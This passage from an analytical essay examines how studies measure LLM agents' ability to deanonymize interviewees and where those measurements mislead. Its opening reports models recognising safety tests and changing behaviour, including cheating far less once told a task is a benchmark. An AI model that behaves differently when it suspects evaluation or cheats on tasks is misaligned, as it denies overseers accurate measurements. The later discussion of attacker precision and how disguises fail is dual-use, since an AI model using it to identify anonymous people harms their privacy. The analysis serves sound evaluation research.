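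Newer models notice tests more often. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within months Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly as much as American models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are closely related to two of the models in AgentDoxx.

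Telling a model that a task is part of a benchmark can have a large effect on its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

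In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

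A model's score on an identification test could be too low or too high if the model responds differently to cases that look like tests. A model that treats the task as a safety evaluation may decline to name anyone, which makes it look less capable. If it treats the interviewee as fictional, it may name people it would otherwise have declined to name. The deanonymization studies discussed here don't measure this effect. Evaluators could estimate part of it by running the same transcripts with and without a sentence that describes the task as a test.

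### Whether a low error rate carries over

Even when a score reflects real ability, the people in the test may be unlike the people an attacker would target. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that one part of their results still applies to everyone:

1. People whose identity an evaluator can check are less guarded than most, because they published it themselves.
2. Tests on such people therefore probably overstate recall.
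3. A well-calibrated attacker abstains when the evidence is thin, so it has no reason to make more wrong guesses about ordinary people than about the people in the test.
4. When such an attacker does name someone, the name is therefore likely to be right, whatever the setting.

The claim that recall is too high is convincing. The claim about wrong guesses depends on the word "calibrated", which means answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. An attacker calibrated for every kind of person would be reliable everywhere by definition, but an evaluator can check calibration only on people whose identities are known.

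Actors offer a useful test because they have more lookalikes than professors do. In AgentDoxx, 90% of the names that models gave with high confidence were right for professors, but only 48% were right for actors. This looks like strong evidence against the argument, but Wen and Li's figures for recall and precision also allow a calculation of how often the models were wrong:

wrong names per 100 transcripts = right names per 100 transcripts × (1 − precision) / precision

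| High-confidence answers | Professors | Actors |
|---|---|---|
| Right names per 100 transcripts | 51 | 6 |
| Wrong names per 100 transcripts | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Precision | 90% | 48% |

The models made wrong guesses about actors barely more often than about professors. Precision fell because they made far fewer correct guesses about actors. These are averages over all 15 configurations, so individual models may behave differently, but they support the claim that the rate of wrong guesses carries over. They also show that the conclusion doesn't follow from that claim, because if recall is much lower for guarded people and the number of wrong guesses stays the same, a larger share of the names will be wrong.

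The precision formula gives the same result. In the earlier worked example, where one query in ten had a match, precision was 97%. If recall falls from 45% to 5% and both error rates stay the same, precision falls to 78%. If only one query in a hundred has a match, the same drop in recall lowers precision from 81% to 32%. Lermen and colleagues' point about overstated recall therefore undermines their conclusion. Precision would recover only if the error rate were much lower than the rate that was sufficient in the test.

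People who try to mislead an attacker are a harder case. When Wen and Li replaced identifying details in transcripts with plausible false ones, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 34.2%, and 44 of the 143 subjects could not be identified by any configuration. Some models detected the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors and kept their original candidate. Wen and Li don't report how many of the failures on these edited transcripts were wrong names. If the models abstained, the argument about wrong guesses still holds. But a false hometown and employer may happen to fit somebody else, and a model that relies on them could confidently name that person.

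The effects of other forms of disguise have varied widely. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) found that several rewriting tools barely affected an attacker's ability to link anonymous chatbot prompts to their author. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, rewriting guided by the attacking agent's reasoning reduced the agent's success to about 1% in an open-world test. How much recall falls for guarded writers probably depends on whether they know which details give them away.

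The meaning of a confidence label also depends on the model and its tools. For six strong configurations on AgentDoxx, answers marked "very high" were only 7 to 22 points more precise than answers marked "high". For Gemini 3.1 Pro, precision was 97% for "very high" answers and 44% for "high" ones. Without web search, the precision of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" answers dropped from 99% to 55%. An attacker could find a new threshold for each model, but that requires labelled cases, which are missing for people who hide their identity.

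Lermen and colleagues reply that their methods work across a broad range of setups. This breadth is good evidence about recall but weaker evidence about errors, because they used each dataset's labels to choose a separate confidence threshold for 90% precision. A stricter test would set the threshold using the LinkedIn profiles and then count the wrong matches that same threshold produces among the film fans.

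Their 5,000 queries without a match don't fill the gap either, because those users came from the same pool and had passed the same activity filters as the rest. The test therefore left out people with little-used accounts.

### Synthetic interviews and real ones

The best configurations named 47.0% to 48.3% of the subjects in AgentDoxx. In the 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li accepted matches for 43 people, or 3.4%. Both numbers come from the same research team and from interviews about AI at work, but the fourteenfold difference between them doesn't measure how unrealistic the synthetic interviews are:

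- **The attacking model differs.** The search of the real interviews relied mainly on GPT-5.4-mini, which was not among the 15 configurations that Wen and Li tested on AgentDoxx.
- **The subjects and the clues differ.** The self-publicists in AgentDoxx include 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 chief executives or founders, and their synthetic interviews may reveal more than real ones do.
- **The scoring differs.** One right name among several was enough on AgentDoxx. A real match usually needed the same name in three of four runs, which may have excluded some correct names.
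- **Nobody can confirm the real matches.** Some of the 43 may be wrong.

The number of matches depends on the standard for accepting one. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) searched the same 1,250 interviews and kept 53, or 4.2%. It also accepted cases where the evidence pointed to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors.

The attacking model may explain less of the gap. After redaction software had masked names and similar identifiers in those 53 interviews, GPT-5.4-mini still identified 40 of the people, compared with 26 for GPT-5.1 and 27 for Gemini 3 Flash. This suggests GPT-5.4-mini isn't a weak attacker, though any model should do fairly well on cases an AI agent had already solved.

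Repeated runs show how noisy such results are, but only for the cases repeated. Li and colleagues attacked 17 interviews twice on the same day with each of three models, and the outcome changed in at most two of the 17. Those results were far more stable than Wen and Li's first search, in which about four in ten confident names failed to recur. But the 17 interviews had already been strongly anonymized, which left few people to identify, so most of the matching outcomes were probably failed identifications.

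Occupation alone doesn't explain the gap either. Professors in AgentDoxx averaged 51%, while Lermen and colleagues accepted nine matches among the 125 real scientists, or 7%. They used an older agent and tried only 33 of the interviews, but the difference is still large for two groups of academics. Much of it probably comes from how much the speakers reveal and how visible they are online.

A fairer comparison would run one model, with one rule for accepting matches, on both sets. On AgentDoxx, the evaluator could see how many right names the three-out-of-four rule rejects and how many wrong ones it accepts. If it accepted a wrong name for 1% of the synthetic transcripts, a similar rate would produce about 12 wrong names in 1,250 real transcripts, casting doubt on more than a quarter of the 43. The results for professors and actors suggest that this rate might carry over reasonably well.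 But GPT-5.4-mini wrote the AgentDoxx interviews, so the comparison would need a different attacker or a different writer.

### Combining constructions

If one test is known to overstate recall and another to understate it, the true figure lies between their scores. This holds only if both tests use the same attacker and measure the same thing, and the evaluator is right about the direction of each bias.

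For the interviews, such a range would currently run from about 3% to 48%, which is too wide to be useful. The lower bound would be too high if enough of the 43 matches are wrong, and a newer model could exceed the upper bound. A third way of constructing cases could narrow the range. Paleka and colleagues had volunteers check the findings about themselves. Ordinary professionals could similarly give an interview under a promise of anonymity, agree to an attempt to identify them, and privately confirm or reject the result. They would probably be more open than people with something to hide, but far less public than the subjects of AgentDoxx.

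The available constructions mostly err on the same side:

| Construction | How it selects people or clues | Likely effect on measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld links | People who published their identity | Too high |
| AgentDoxx | People who publicised themselves, with clues from their own web pages | Too high |
| Split Reddit histories | People who wrote at least 200 comments | Too high |
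| Consenting volunteers | People willing to face an investigation | Probably too high |
| Accepted matches in real interviews | Cases with enough evidence to convince a researcher | Too low, unless wrong matches outnumber missed ones |

The first four results can agree closely and still all be too high. Adding another test of the same kind would make the average more precise but no more accurate. The lowest of the four results would be the most informative because it would set the tightest upper limit.

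Evaluators can also use each construction for the quantity it measures best. Withheld links can give an upper limit on recall, and invented people with no real counterpart can show how often an agent names someone when no correct answer exists. Evaluators can then put both numbers into the precision formula for any assumed share of findable people. This works only if both tests use the same agent and confidence threshold, and if the invented people are as easy to mistake for strangers as real people are.

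Some biases come from the attacker and affect every construction. If a developer trained its next model to refuse identification requests, scores on withheld links, split profiles and synthetic interviews could all fall, but their agreement would not be evidence that the model had lost the ability to identify people.
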